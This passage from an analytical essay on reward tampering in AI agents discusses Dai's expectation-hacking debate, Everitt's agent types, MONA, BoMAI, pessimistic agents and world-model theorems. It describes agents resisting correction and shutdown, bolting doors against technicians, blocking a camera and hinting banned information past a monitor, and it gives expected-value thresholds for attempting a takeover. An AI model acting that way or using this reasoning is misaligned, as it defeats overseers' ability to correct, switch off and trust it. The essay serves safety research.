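A second design scores every plan with the agent's current reward function, even if the plan would change that function. The realistic and ignorant agents used their utility functions in much the same way. Suppose Everitt and colleagues' world of rocks and diamonds contains three rocks worth −1 each and two diamonds worth +1 each. A standard agent can change the value of rocks to +1, collect everything and receive 5. An agent that plans with its current function scores the same plan at −1, because it still counts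 each rock as −1. It scores collecting only the diamonds at 2, so it does that instead.

Everitt and colleagues point out a drawback of each version. The realistic one has a reason to stop its designers from correcting the function, much as Pope expects the trash robot to resist retraining. The ignorant one has no such reason, but it also has no reason to protect the function from accidental changes.

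Planning with the current function doesn't by itself prevent input tampering. The designers would also have to apply the function to the world model's representation of the floor, as Hibbard proposes. The robot would then depend on that model the whole time it was working. If the model represented a wet, dirty floor as clean, the robot would leave the dirt there until a later observation exposed the error.

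## Whether the agent would also falsify its own expectations

An agent that has secured a high reward could make itself believe that nothing threatens the reward, which would be easier than dealing with real threats. This possibility came up in a 2019 online discussion of Manheim's argument that reward hacking acts as a safety valve. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that a superintelligent AI with a hacked reward would probably want to protect itself and its reward from outsiders, including operators trying to shut it down. Dai thought it could be sure of this protection only by taking over the universe and leaving no other agents except ones that shared its goals.

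Another commenter replied that the AI would find it much easier to hack its own "expectation operator", the part that turns its world model into a forecast of future reward. It could then predict with certainty that it would survive. The commenter saw no reason for an AI that was already wireheading to stop short of this.

If the commenter is right, defenders of the harmless view can answer most of the threats in Cohen's argument. A robot certain that no technician will ever come has no reason to find out when one is coming. It would have no use for accurate beliefs, and people could switch it off without a struggle.

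### Judging the edit beforehand

Dai answered that it is very easy to build an AI that wouldn't do this. The AI only has to use its *current* expectation operator when it decides whether to change that operator.

Suppose the cleaning robot has fixed its reward at 10 per step and looks 100 steps ahead, so it stands to collect 1,000. There is a 10% chance that the technician will come in straight away and cut off the reward for good. The robot has three options:

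- It can do nothing. It then has a 90% chance of 1,000 and a 10% chance of nothing, so it expects 900.
- It can bolt the door, which removes the risk but costs 20 in lost reward. It then expects 980.
- It can edit its forecasts so that they put the risk at zero. This costs nothing, but the technician is as likely to come as before, so it expects 900.

After the edit, the robot would forecast a total of 1,000, which is more than it would get by bolting the door. But it chooses before the edit, when it predicts that it would later *expect* 1,000 but *receive* 900 on average. The robot maximizes what it receives, so it bolts the door.

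The edit would also do some harm. Once the robot believed the risk was zero, it would leave the door open, because bolting it would seem to give up 20 for nothing. It would then do 80 worse than under the best plan, so an accurate belief about the technician is worth 80 to a robot that already has its maximum reward.

That value depends on the robot being able to use the belief. If bolting the door reduced the robot's total by 150, the best plan would be to do nothing and expect 900. The edit would also be worth 900, so the robot would have no reason to make it or avoid it. The same is true once the door is bolted, if the bolt removes all the risk. Dai's argument applies only to beliefs that might change what the agent does, and the agent could let its other beliefs become false without losing anything.

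The commenter asked why an agent would change its reward but leave its forecasts alone, when both seem to be parts of the same machinery. A third participant pointed out that the agent would forecast more reward from setting the reward channel to its maximum, but not from setting the forecast to certainty.

Dai also compared this agent with a paperclip-maximizing AI, which contains its utility function and can refuse to rewrite it for the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot. A reward-maximizer usually can't reason this way, because its reward function is part of whatever sends the reward, so the agent sees that function as one more thing in the world it could change. Dai thought designers would find this kind of tampering much harder to prevent than forecast hacking, and it is also more damaging. The easiest agent to build may therefore be one that corrupts its reward but keeps an accurate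 model of its enemies.

### When false confidence would pay

Dai's answer assumes that the agent's forecasts have no effect on its reward except through its actions. That assumption would fail if, for example, the designers computed the robot's reward from its own beliefs, as 10 minus the number of dirt patches it believes are on the floor. A false belief that the floor is clean would then bring a real reward of 10 at every step, and the robot's current forecasts would correctly predict this. A person who puts off a medical test to avoid worrying is in a similar position, because worry is unpleasant in itself.

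Even this robot would have no reason to deceive itself about the technician. Its reward depends on what it believes about the dirt, and the technician could still cut off that reward. It would gain by falsifying its belief about the dirt and keeping its beliefs about the technician accurate, provided it could edit them separately.

An AI might also contain a part that benefits from inflated forecasts. *Superintelligence and wireheading* describes a hypothetical AI with several modules, including one that rates the predicted outcome of each plan and another that picks a plan. If the picking module became very good at getting high ratings, it might choose actions that make the rating module give inflated ratings in future, or rewire that module to do so. The picking module would then have a reason to protect the rewired module to keep the ratings high.

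A reader of that essay asked why anyone would train the picking module to raise the ratings of future decisions, when its job is to make the current decision well. The objection holds if designers train the module on one decision at a time, because it then gains nothing from ratings it will receive later. But if its training did reward it for later ratings, Dai's rule wouldn't stop it from trying to raise them, because they would in effect be its reward.

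### The robot that maximizes blue

The commenter who proposed the expectation hack came to agree that Dai's argument applies to one kind of wireheading. An example is a robot whose reward is the number of blue pixels its camera sees. The robot predicts that it would get a high reward by holding a blue screen in front of the camera, so it does that and then tries to reduce the chance that anyone will take the screen away.

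But the robot hasn't changed anything inside itself. The commenter thought this was hardly wireheading, since the robot works as well as ever and its designers gave it a foolish goal. The harder question was when an agent would rewrite its own program but leave its forecasts intact.

In the commenter's second version, the robot doesn't understand that it is part of the world it is modelling. It examines the computers around it and finds a program in which a certain number is high whenever its reward is high. The program is the robot's own, but its world model doesn't include that fact. If the number has matched the reward on each of the last thousand steps, the robot predicts that writing a million there will bring it a reward of a million. It changes the number as it would change anything else around it, and so modifies itself by accident.

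The result depends on which number the robot overwrote. If it overwrote its forecast of future reward, every plan would look equally good to it. This is the outcome the commenter first suggested, except that the robot never chose to deceive itself and might not even receive any extra reward.

Or the number may have been the output of the function that counts blue pixels. The commenter argued that this robot would also stop worrying about the rest of the world, because the function now returns the same large number whatever happens. That follows if the robot uses the function to score the futures it imagines, since being switched off would then score as well as anything else. If it uses the function only on pictures it receives, it gets nothing once it is switched off, so it still has a reason to stay on.

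Dai's rule doesn't prevent this accident, because its protection depends on how accurately the agent models itself. The robot judged the change with its current forecasts, as the rule requires, but those forecasts left out the fact that the program was its own.

A more careful robot might discover the problem by making a small change first. If it added 10 to the number and the number was only a forecast, it would expect 10 more than before but not receive the extra 10. That shortfall would be evidence that the number doesn't cause reward. The test works only if the first change is small enough that the robot can still plan properly.

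The commenter expected an agent with its own utility function and a decent world model to avoid the accident, because it would recognize that the number is only correlated with good outcomes. A reward-maximizer is more vulnerable because it isn't given the reward function. It has to learn from experience what brings reward, and a number that has always matched its reward looks like a plausible cause. One participant asked whether there was also a case in which the agent would modify itself on purpose, but the discussion ended without an answer.

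Accidents of this kind probably require an agent with an unusual mix of abilities. Tomasik (2014) suggests, while calling the argument speculative, that many agents will avoid wireheading because they are either too dumb to know how or smart enough to see that it would serve their current goals badly. The blue robot is in between, since it can rewrite a program but can't recognize the program as itself.

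Another participant in the 2019 discussion described a similar case, an AI whose only goal is to maximize the current in one of its own wires. If it gained access to its internals before it understood what it was, or before it began thinking about the distant future, it might put a high voltage through itself and burn out. The participant thought designers would be unlikely to produce such specific conditions. The AI might also have written a second AI beforehand, one that cared about the current in the first one's wire. The second AI could then recover the burned-out circuit boards from the trash and devote enormous resources to protecting and powering them, much like the helper program in Cohen's argument.

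### Three ways to value a change to oneself

The hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues give these cases a more exact form. All three calculate the value of an action in the same general way:

value = expected [*u* + γ*V*]

Here *u* is the score of the next step, *V* is the value of everything after it, and γ is the discount factor. The agents differ in which utility function they use for the scores and which policy, or rule for choosing actions, they expect to follow afterwards.

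| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects its later actions to come from | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future utility function | either policy | it may care only about surviving |
| Ignorant | its current utility function | its current policy | it may damage itself |
| Realistic | its current utility function | its future policy | it resists modification |

The hedonistic agent is the deliberate case missing from the 2019 discussion. Everitt and colleagues imagine an AI that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1 whatever happens. It deliberately does so, and then only needs to make sure that nobody changes its utility function back.

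In the model, these agents can rewrite their utility functions or policies, but not their predictions about what they will observe. The results are still relevant to the expectation hack, because a false belief about the technician matters only by changing what the cleaning robot does. The edit has the same effect as replacing a policy that bolts the door with one that leaves it open.

A realistic robot foresees that it would leave the door open, so it values the edit at 900. It refuses the edit, bolts the door and expects 980. This is Dai's argument in formal terms.

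An ignorant robot assumes that it will go on to bolt the door whatever it does to itself. It expects 980 with or without the edit, so it has no preference and might make the edit by chance. It would then leave the door open and receive 900 on average. Everitt and colleagues note that designers typically get an ignorant agent when they build it as though its actions could never affect the agent itself. The blue robot makes the same mistake. Their example of an action that does affect the agent is a Mars rover driving into a rock and damaging its own computer. The blue robot is worse off than the ignorant one in one respect, because a misleading correlation gives it a reason to make the edit.

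The hedonistic robot scores the future with its future utility function but predicts the future with its current beliefs. Editing its beliefs would not change the scores, so it would gain no more from the edit than the ignorant robot would. It would do better to rewrite its utility function so that every outcome scored the maximum. Its beliefs could then remain perfectly accurate, but it would have no further use for them unless someone might reverse the change.

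An agent would value the edit at 1,000 and seek it out only if it judged the edit by the forecasts it would have *afterwards*. Such an agent would be hedonistic about its beliefs as well as its values. The question "why stop early?" makes most sense when asked about this agent. Dai is right that designers can easily avoid building it, at least when they write the planning rule themselves.

Under the proof about realistic agents, the protection also lasts through many rounds of self-modification. An agent that starts with the best policy by its own standard won't install a successor that would act worse after even one observation it might receive, because installing it would have a lower expected value. The successor is therefore also the best by the original standard, and the same reasoning applies to whatever it installs next. Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one best policy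 does not modify itself, which is true of ignorant agents too.

The guarantee covers only the situations the agent's actions lead to. A successor might act badly in situations it will never reach, so a robot that never leaves the building could lose its map of the street without contradicting the theorem.

A realistic agent may also make itself less accurate without choosing a false belief. Designers often make a learning agent sometimes try random actions so that it doesn't get stuck with a wrong model of the world. Everitt and colleagues point out that this usually lowers the reward the agent expects, so a realistic agent may stop itself from taking random actions. Suppose the cleaning robot has to wander at random on one step in every hundred, and loses its reward of 10 each time. If it is confident enough that the office has only one door, it will expect to gain by deleting the instruction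 to wander. If there is a second door, the robot may then never discover it, and the technician can come in through it.

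## Whether maximum reward leaves anything worth defending

A technician who comes in through a second door the cleaning robot hasn't discovered matters to the robot only if it has something to lose. Even a robot receiving the maximum reward of 10 can lose later reward, because a reward of 10 now doesn't guarantee 10 at the next step. How much that possible loss matters to the robot depends on how far ahead it looks and how great the risk is.

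### What security is worth

Count the maximum reward as 1 per step, and suppose that at each step there is a chance *h* that something ends the reward for good, such as a technician, a fire or a power cut. The agent receives 1 now. With probability 1 − *h* the reward survives to the next step, where the agent is in the same position as before, except that everything is multiplied by the discount factor γ. The value *V* of the whole stream is therefore

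*V* = 1 + γ(1 − *h*)*V*, which rearranges to *V* = 1/(1 − γ(1 − *h*)).

| Chance of losing the reward at each step | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3 | 1.9802 |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 1.9980 |
| 0.01% | 99.0 | 1.9998 |
| 0 | 100 | 2 |

In all of these cases, the agent gets the maximum reward at every step for as long as the reward lasts. But for a far-sighted agent (γ = 0.99), cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% adds about 41 to the value of its future. For a short-sighted agent (γ = 0.5), the same cut adds less than 0.02. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, multiply values like these by 1 − γ so that they always lie between 0 and 1. On that scale, a 1% risk leaves the short-sighted agent with 0.99 of the most it could have, so the harmless view is nearly right about that agent. The view is badly wrong about the far-sighted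 agent, which is left with 0.50.

Each further cut in the risk adds less value. At γ = 0.99, going from 0.1% to 0.01% adds 8, and removing the risk adds only 1 more. The gains shrink because discounting caps the total at 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here, but they don't reach zero until the risk does. An agent that didn't discount at all would value the stream at 1/*h*, so each tenfold cut would multiply the value by ten, from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000. Having the agent maximize its average reward instead of the total wouldn't remove the incentive to reduce risk either, as Cohen points out on Hear This Idea, since the average also rises the longer the reward lasts.

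### When a small gain is enough

An agent at its maximum reward has no other use for its time and energy, so even a tiny gain in security can determine what it does. Cohen's comet defense example depends on this. If a million years of reward are at stake and the agent doesn't discount future reward, cutting the risk from one in a million to one in ten million is worth at most nine ten-millionths of that reward, or about eleven months' worth. The agent should build the defense if doing so means giving up less reward than that.

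The defense also has to be safe to build. If building it adds more than nine in ten million to the chance of losing everything, the agent does better without it. An agent that people could still switch off would surely run a bigger risk than that by starting to build rockets. Tiny gains can explain why an agent that had already taken over would keep adding to its defenses, but they don't explain well why it would take over in the first place.

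The larger risks in the table explain that better. Suppose the agent can try to seize complete control. If it succeeds, the risk falls to zero and its future is worth 100. If it fails, people switch it off at once and it gets nothing. At γ = 0.99 and a risk of 1% per step, its future is worth 50.3 if it does nothing, so the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 50%. The threshold rises to 91% at a risk of 0.1%, and to 99% at 0.01%. For the short-sighted agent, it is 99% even at a risk of 1%.

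So a far-sighted agent has little reason to risk open conflict unless it expects people to interfere soon. Its operators' readiness to switch it off protects them, but also gives it more reason to fight. The calculation leaves out quieter options, such as hiding the tampering, which would make open conflict less attractive if they lowered the risk of interference.

Designers could try to make the agent stop reducing risk earlier by penalizing effort. Suppose every tenfold cut in risk adds a penalty of 0.01 per step. Starting from a risk of 1% at γ = 0.99, the first cut raises the value from 50.3 to 90.1 and the second raises it to 97.0. A third would lower it to 96.9, so the agent stops at 0.01%. But if the designers subtract the penalty from the reward, an agent that controls its reward can still set it to 1. They would have to put the penalty into the rule the agent uses to compare plans,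 and Cohen says it is unclear how to do that.

Another option is an agent that ignores any change in its chances smaller than, say, one in 100,000. It would ignore the comet. But its behavior would depend on how it grouped its risks. A thousand separate dangers of one in a million each add up to about one in a thousand. The agent would ignore every one of them if it considered them one at a time, but a fortress that removed them all would improve its chances by much more than the limit.

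### Short horizons

When the discount factor γ is 0, the value of the reward stream is 1, however high the risk. A fully myopic agent chooses each action only for the next reward, so once that reward is at its maximum, the agent has no reason to defend it or learn about later threats to it. It is hard to get useful work out of such an agent, because most tasks need some steps that bring reward only later.

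*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses an overseer to supply the missing foresight. The overseer estimates how useful each action will be for the rest of the task and adds that estimate to the immediate reward. Training then optimizes each step by itself. The agent can learn multi-step plans, but only if every step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

One test involves a simple form of input tampering. An agent on a grid is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the agent's reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. The agent can collect the reward for both boxes by using one to block the camera's view. If the honest route takes 10 steps and the dishonest one takes 30, the total rewards are 0.9 and 1.7.

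An agent that looked one step ahead and had good advice did the task properly. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues made the advice less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but they could still find one long enough for the task and too short for the agent to learn to block the camera. That is encouraging, though the grid was small enough for the designers to see at what horizon the cheating began.

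They also used causal diagrams to prove which things the agent has reason to control. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all its later rewards, while the myopic one has an incentive to control only its current situation, reward and approval. The myopic agent still has reason to fool the overseer about the present action and to tamper in any way that takes a single step, so a robot that could overwrite its reward number in one move would do so. Myopia removes the reason to defend the reward, but it removes the reason to tamper only when tampering takes longer than the horizon.

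The advice must not depend on how things turn out. In another experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loans. Nationality predicted the right decision, so a model that secretly passed it on would score higher. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made from the rewritten text, the myopic model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewrites.

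Myopic training has two further drawbacks. The agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognize, such as the 37th move of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program in its second game against Lee Sedol, which first looked like a blunder. Myopic training also removes only one source of long-term goals, so a model that picked up such goals elsewhere might still pursue them. This is a real possibility for language models.

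Designers may also want a horizon of an hour instead of one step. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world in an hour, but warns that if a clock decides when the hour is over, the agent could gain by stopping the clock. Designers should therefore compare the hour with the time it would take to break the clock, which may be much less than the time it would take to conquer the world.

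### A sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), an agent that looks further ahead but should still gain nothing from power over the outside world. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator inside. It can only print text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

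BoMAI maximizes only the reward of the current episode. It can't affect anything outside its box until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that reward, so power over the world would come too late to be of use. In the usual proposals for boxing an AI, the AI talks to people outside the box and might persuade them to act for it while it is still receiving rewards.

The agent can still become very capable because it learns from all its earlier episodes. How far ahead it counts reward doesn't limit how much of its past it can learn from. A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, more often when the agent expects to learn a lot from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the chance that it calls on the mentor falls towards zero.

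The weak point is that the rewards from a finished episode are stored in a computer, where someone could change them. The agent might be uncertain whether its reward is the number the operator gave or the number in the computer's memory. The two have always matched, like the numbers on the box and in the camera in Cohen's later argument. If the stored number is what counts, the agent could gain by tricking the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that overwrites it.

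Cohen and colleagues respond by making the agent favor world models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that includes the outside world's reactions to the agent's actions should need more memory than one in which the outside world stays frozen until the door opens. Each extra cell of memory multiplies a model's starting probability by a number β between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, twenty extra cells make a model about a million times less probable. If the dangerous models do need more memory, a small enough β makes it as likely as the designers want that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless ones.

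That condition is an assumption. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence in ten simulated control tasks and found that successful agents for larger tasks tended to use wider neural networks. They present this evidence as preliminary, and it is far from enough to establish the claim they need. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, and nobody could run the algorithm because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. For the period before the guarantee applies, they can only argue informally that the agent would learn that an open door ends its reward well before it knew enough about the outside to make plans there.

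Under this design, the agent is safe once it correctly believes that nothing it causes in the outside world can raise its reward, so an accurate world model makes it less dangerous.

Inside the room, the agent still has reason to tamper and to defend. It benefits from convincing the operator, whether or not what it prints is true, and from keeping the door shut. Suppose the operator feels ill with 30 steps left and asks whether the symptoms need urgent treatment. If the true answer is yes, the agent could lose up to 30 in reward by giving it.

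The agent could even threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues answer that it could act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. This seems right for threats, but the agent might also persuade the operator of a harmful idea, which the operator then spreads after leaving. The agent would gain nothing from the idea spreading, so this would have to happen by accident.

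### Pessimism about the unknown

Cohen and Hutter tried to make an agent cautious without shortening its horizon. Their agent takes its world models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passes a set level, such as 95%. It judges each plan by whichever of these models predicts the least reward, and chooses the plan with the best worst case.

Suppose the agent assigns 60% probability to the model in which reward is whatever the camera sees, and 39% to the model in which reward depends on whether its operators are satisfied. Doing the task earns a reward of 0.6 under either model. Tampering earns 1 under the camera model but only 0.2 under the other, because it would upset the operators. An ordinary agent expects about 0.68 from tampering and 0.59 from the task, so it tampers. The pessimistic agent does the task, because its worst case is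 0.6 for the task and 0.2 for tampering. It also has no reason to test the two models, since testing could only lower its worst case.

The protection disappears if the agent becomes confident enough in the camera model. If the level were 50% instead of 95%, the agent would keep only that model and would tamper. Cohen and Hutter call their argument about wireheading informal and advise readers to take the danger more seriously than the reassurance.

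There is a proof that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause an event that has never happened before. The agent judges each plan by its worst case across a group of models. One possible model matches reality perfectly until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Experience can't refute this model until the event happens. If the agent keeps it in the group, causing the event has a worst case of zero reward, so the agent does something else, or asks a human mentor to choose if every plan looks worthless.

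The guarantee requires the agent to be very pessimistic. The agent's chance of causing the event is at most the share of probability it leaves out of the group, divided by the starting probability of the model that predicts disaster. If that model starts at one in a million and the designers will accept a 1% chance, the agent may leave out no more than one hundred-millionth of the probability. Letting the mentor act for a long time beforehand could make this requirement easier to meet.

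Such an agent has little reason to attempt a takeover, since nobody has ever achieved one, but it could still have a strong reason to take ordinary precautions. Suppose it somehow already has the maximum reward, and thinks it 90% likely that the risk of losing it is 0.01% per step and 10% likely that the risk is 1%. At γ = 0.99, an ordinary agent values its future at 94.1, so a lock that removed all risk would be worth about 6. An agent that is 95% pessimistic has to include the 1% possibility and values its future at 50.3, so the same lock is worth almost 50. Pessimism makes tampering and untried defenses less appealing, but it can make familiar defenses more appealing. Once the agent has tampered, the guarantee no longer covers further tampering.

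The algorithm is as impractical as BoMAI's. On Hear This Idea, Cohen praises a related but practical algorithm called RAMBO, in which one neural network chooses actions while another searches for the worst predictions that still fit past data. Cohen thinks a scaled-up version could plausibly be both safe and superhuman.

### Rewards of only 0 or 1

If reward has no upper limit, threats of punishment are useless. The agent in *AIXIjs* could set its reward to about 10<sup>16</sup>, and an agent would accept a penalty of 1,000 or a one-in-a-million chance of success for a reward that large. One proposal is to build an agent that treats every reward other than 0 or 1 as 0. This rule has to be part of how the agent chooses its actions, because the agent could remove a cap on the reward signal.

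A takeover would then make sense only if it made a reward of 1 more likely. If the agent has a 95% chance of getting a 1 when it cooperates and an 80% chance when it tries to take over, it cooperates. To keep the odds that way, the designers have to catch real takeovers and rarely punish good behavior by mistake. These aims conflict, because ignoring some alarms to avoid mistaken punishments also lets some takeovers through. A superintelligence might also finish a takeover before anyone could react. The person who proposed this design concluded that it probably wasn't safe.

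Over many steps, an agent with binary rewards is in the same position as the agent in the table, which also gets at most 1 per step. It can't be tempted by an enormous reward, but it still has a reason to tamper whenever it isn't sure of getting a 1, and to defend the 1 once it has it.

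## How much of the world a defender of its reward must model

An agent defending its reward needs to be right about only some things. Its world model can lack breadth, because it leaves out parts of the world, or precision, because its estimates are inexact, and these two faults don't harm the agent equally.

Suppose that at every step the technician has a 2% chance of ending the cleaning robot's reward and a leaking pipe has a 1% chance, and the robot can guard against only one of them. If it estimates the chances at 5% and 1%, it guards against the technician, as it would have done with the true figures, so the mistake does no harm. If it ranks the threats the wrong way round, it guards against the pipe and faces a risk of 2% per step instead of 1%. After 100 steps, its chance of still having its reward is then 13% instead of 37%.

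Accuracy helps only when it changes a choice, and an estimate can be good enough for one choice but too rough for another. If the robot estimates the two threats at 5% and 3%, it still guards against the right one, but it believes the remaining risk is 3% per step when the true figure is 1%. A far-sighted robot (γ = 0.99) would then value its future at about 25 instead of 50, on the scale where complete safety is worth 100. The true figures justify gambling on seizing complete control only above a 50% chance of success, but this robot would gamble at 30%, so a poor model of its enemies doesn't necessarily make an agent safer for them.

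The same rule applies to gaps in breadth. If a worn fuse has a 4% chance of cutting the power and the robot knows nothing about fuses, it guards against the technician and faces a total risk of about 5%, when it could have reduced that risk to 3%. If the fuse's chance is only 0.5%, the robot's ignorance doesn't raise its risk, because it would have guarded against the technician even if it had known about the fuse.

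### Competence at many goals

Some theorems seem to show that a capable agent needs more than a patchy model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, however its designers built or trained it. Their proof recovers the model from the agent's choices alone.

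Suppose someone wants to know the probability *p* that the office door opens when the robot pushes it. They ask the robot to push the door 100 times, but first to commit to "at most *r* openings" by moving left or "more than *r* openings" by moving right. The robot meets its goal if the option it chose turns out to be correct, so a competent robot chooses the likelier one. As the person raises *r* from 0 to 100, the robot switches from "more than" to "at most". If it switches at around 70, *p* is around 0.7.

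The accuracy of this method depends on two numbers. The first, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the longest goals the agent can handle. The second, δ, is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

With *n* = 101, the method recovers a probability of 0.5 to within 0.07 from a flawless agent, and to within 0.1 from an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one.

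The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, which matter most to a defender. At *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 101, the possible error is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself. Under the theorem, a very capable agent could still treat a 1% danger as if it didn't exist. Even a flawless agent would have to handle goals with nearly 1,600 sub-goals before the theorem guaranteed estimates within half a percentage point, which is enough to tell a 2% threat from a 1% threat. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, may never have to learn some unlikely transitions.

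Another test of the method used agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's competence assumption. The average error in the recovered model still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. So the result doesn't seem to depend on perfect generality, at least in an environment this small.

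A second theorem covers myopic agents, whose goals concern only the next step. Even if such an agent chooses perfectly, we can't use its choices to put useful bounds on the environment's probabilities. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It can rank its options correctly even if every estimate is wrong, like the robot that put the technician at 5%.

### Whether a defender meets the conditions

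An agent that only defends its reward doesn't fit these theorems well. It has one goal, while the proof assumes an agent that will accept bets about any part of its environment. Defending the reward may involve many smaller tasks, such as keeping the door shut and the power on, but none of them requires the robot to know how well a mop removes coffee.

The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so nothing it does is irreversible. A defender, however, worries mainly about an irreversible loss. The questioner can have the robot push a door 100 times, but can't have the technician permanently switch the robot off 100 times. The proof further assumes that the environment's probabilities never change and that the agent sees its full state. But people change their tactics, and a robot with a photograph over its lens sees very little. The theorem doesn't apply when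 these conditions fail, though the agent might still need a broad model for some other reason.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, and separately showed that it holds for a much smaller set of goals. These goals still concern the real state of the world. Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals concern only its observations might not need to know anything about the world. If every state looks the same to it, its best policy doesn't depend on what its actions really do. A robot looking at a photograph is in roughly this position, as long as nothing can switch it off.

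Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that the agent do well on average. The proofs rest on a simple formula for a choice between two actions. If the agent picks the worse action with probability *w*, the fraction of the best possible success rate that it loses is

*w* × (best success rate − other success rate) / best success rate.

If the robot with two threats guards against the technician, its reward stays safe for one step with probability 0.99. If it guards against the pipe, the probability is 0.98. A robot that always chooses wrongly therefore loses only about 1% of the best possible success rate, so good performance over one step is almost no evidence that it has ranked the threats correctly. If the robot must keep the same choice for 100 steps, the success rates are 37% and 13%, and always choosing wrongly loses 64% of the best possible rate. To stay within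 5% of that rate, it must choose correctly at least 92% of the time.

Nayebi also shows that an agent that sees only part of its environment needs memory that separates histories with different likely outcomes. For example, a robot about to cover its lens should remember whether it has just seen the technician in the corridor. But this result applies only to differences that the agent's tasks test, and no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must tell apart situations that make no difference to its goals.

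### A model for a single goal

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated exactly how much an agent with only one goal has to know in a simple case. They asked how much someone who knew nothing about an environment with *n* states and *m* actions would learn about it from being told the best policy for one reward function. The answer is *n* log<sub>2</sub> *m* bits. For an office with 1,000 states and four actions, that is 2,000 bits, or two bits per state, which is just enough to name the best action in each one. A complete model of the same office would need almost four million probabilities.

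The result holds for every reward function except a constant one, an exception that matters for wireheading. If the robot gets a reward of 1 in every state, all policies are equally good, and its policy needn't contain any information about the office. If there is even one state in which the robot is off and gets less, the best policy contains the full 2,000 bits. By this measure, the best policy for a robot that has tampered but can still lose its reward contains as much information as the best policy for one that does its job, though about different things.

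That comparison probably exaggerates what a real defender would need. It assumes that the agent always finds the best action, however slight the advantage, and that every set of probabilities is equally likely at the outset. In a real office, most of the robot's possible actions would not noticeably affect its risk of losing power. The 2,000 bits also specify how the actions rank without determining the value of any probability, so they don't conflict with the theorem about myopic agents.

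*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) describes more directly what a model can leave out. An agent that plans with a model repeatedly calculates an action's value, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that might follow. The paper calls two models *value equivalent* if these calculations give the same results with either model for all the policies and value estimates the agent will use.

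Suppose the robot has fixed its reward at 1. It assigns a value of 50 to any state in which it is running and 0 to being off. If it leaves the door unbolted, the true probabilities for the next step are 60% for a clean office, 30% for a dirty one and 10% for being off. In an inaccurate model, they are 10%, 80% and 10%. With either set of probabilities, the robot calculates the value of leaving the door unbolted as 1 + 0.99 × 0.9 × 50, or 45.55, so it loses nothing by using the inaccurate model, even though that model is badly wrong about the dirt.

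The more purposes an agent uses its model for, the more accurate the model must be. Each policy or estimate of value that the model has to support can rule out some of the inaccurate models, until only the true one remains. This agrees with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. An agent needs a complete model if it has enough different goals, but can manage with a narrow one if it has only one goal.

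A narrow model can even work better. Grimm and colleagues limited how complex the models could be in small test environments, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained to predict everything. A defender with limited memory therefore has a reason to leave the dirt out of its model and use the space to model the technician.

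The risk of modeling only part of the world is leaving out the wrong part. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, studied robot arms that move blocks on a table. A planner that considered only the actions likely to achieve something useful earned more reward than one that used a full world model. But when the researchers gave a planner a perfect simulator and little time to search, mistakes about which actions were worth considering made it fail catastrophically, because it didn't use the simulator on the right actions.

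### Opponents and the causes of reward

A defender has one goal but may face many different circumstances, and an earlier theorem fits that situation better. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) kept the agent's goal fixed and changed its environment. They proved that, in almost all the decision tasks they considered, an agent that copes well with a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. The model has to include only the direct and indirect causes of the agent's success, and it may miss weak ones if the agent is imperfect.

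The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as labeling pictures, so it doesn't apply to a robot that bolts a door. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

A defender can need a much broader model of the world than it first appears, because indirect causes can also threaten its reward. Once the robot has covered its lens, dirt on the floor no longer lowers its reward directly. But people complain about dirty floors, and complaints bring the technician. The robot therefore has a reason to know how the floor looks to the people who might complain, and might even have a reason to mop it. If someone automates the complaints or moves the office, the facts the robot needs to know change again.

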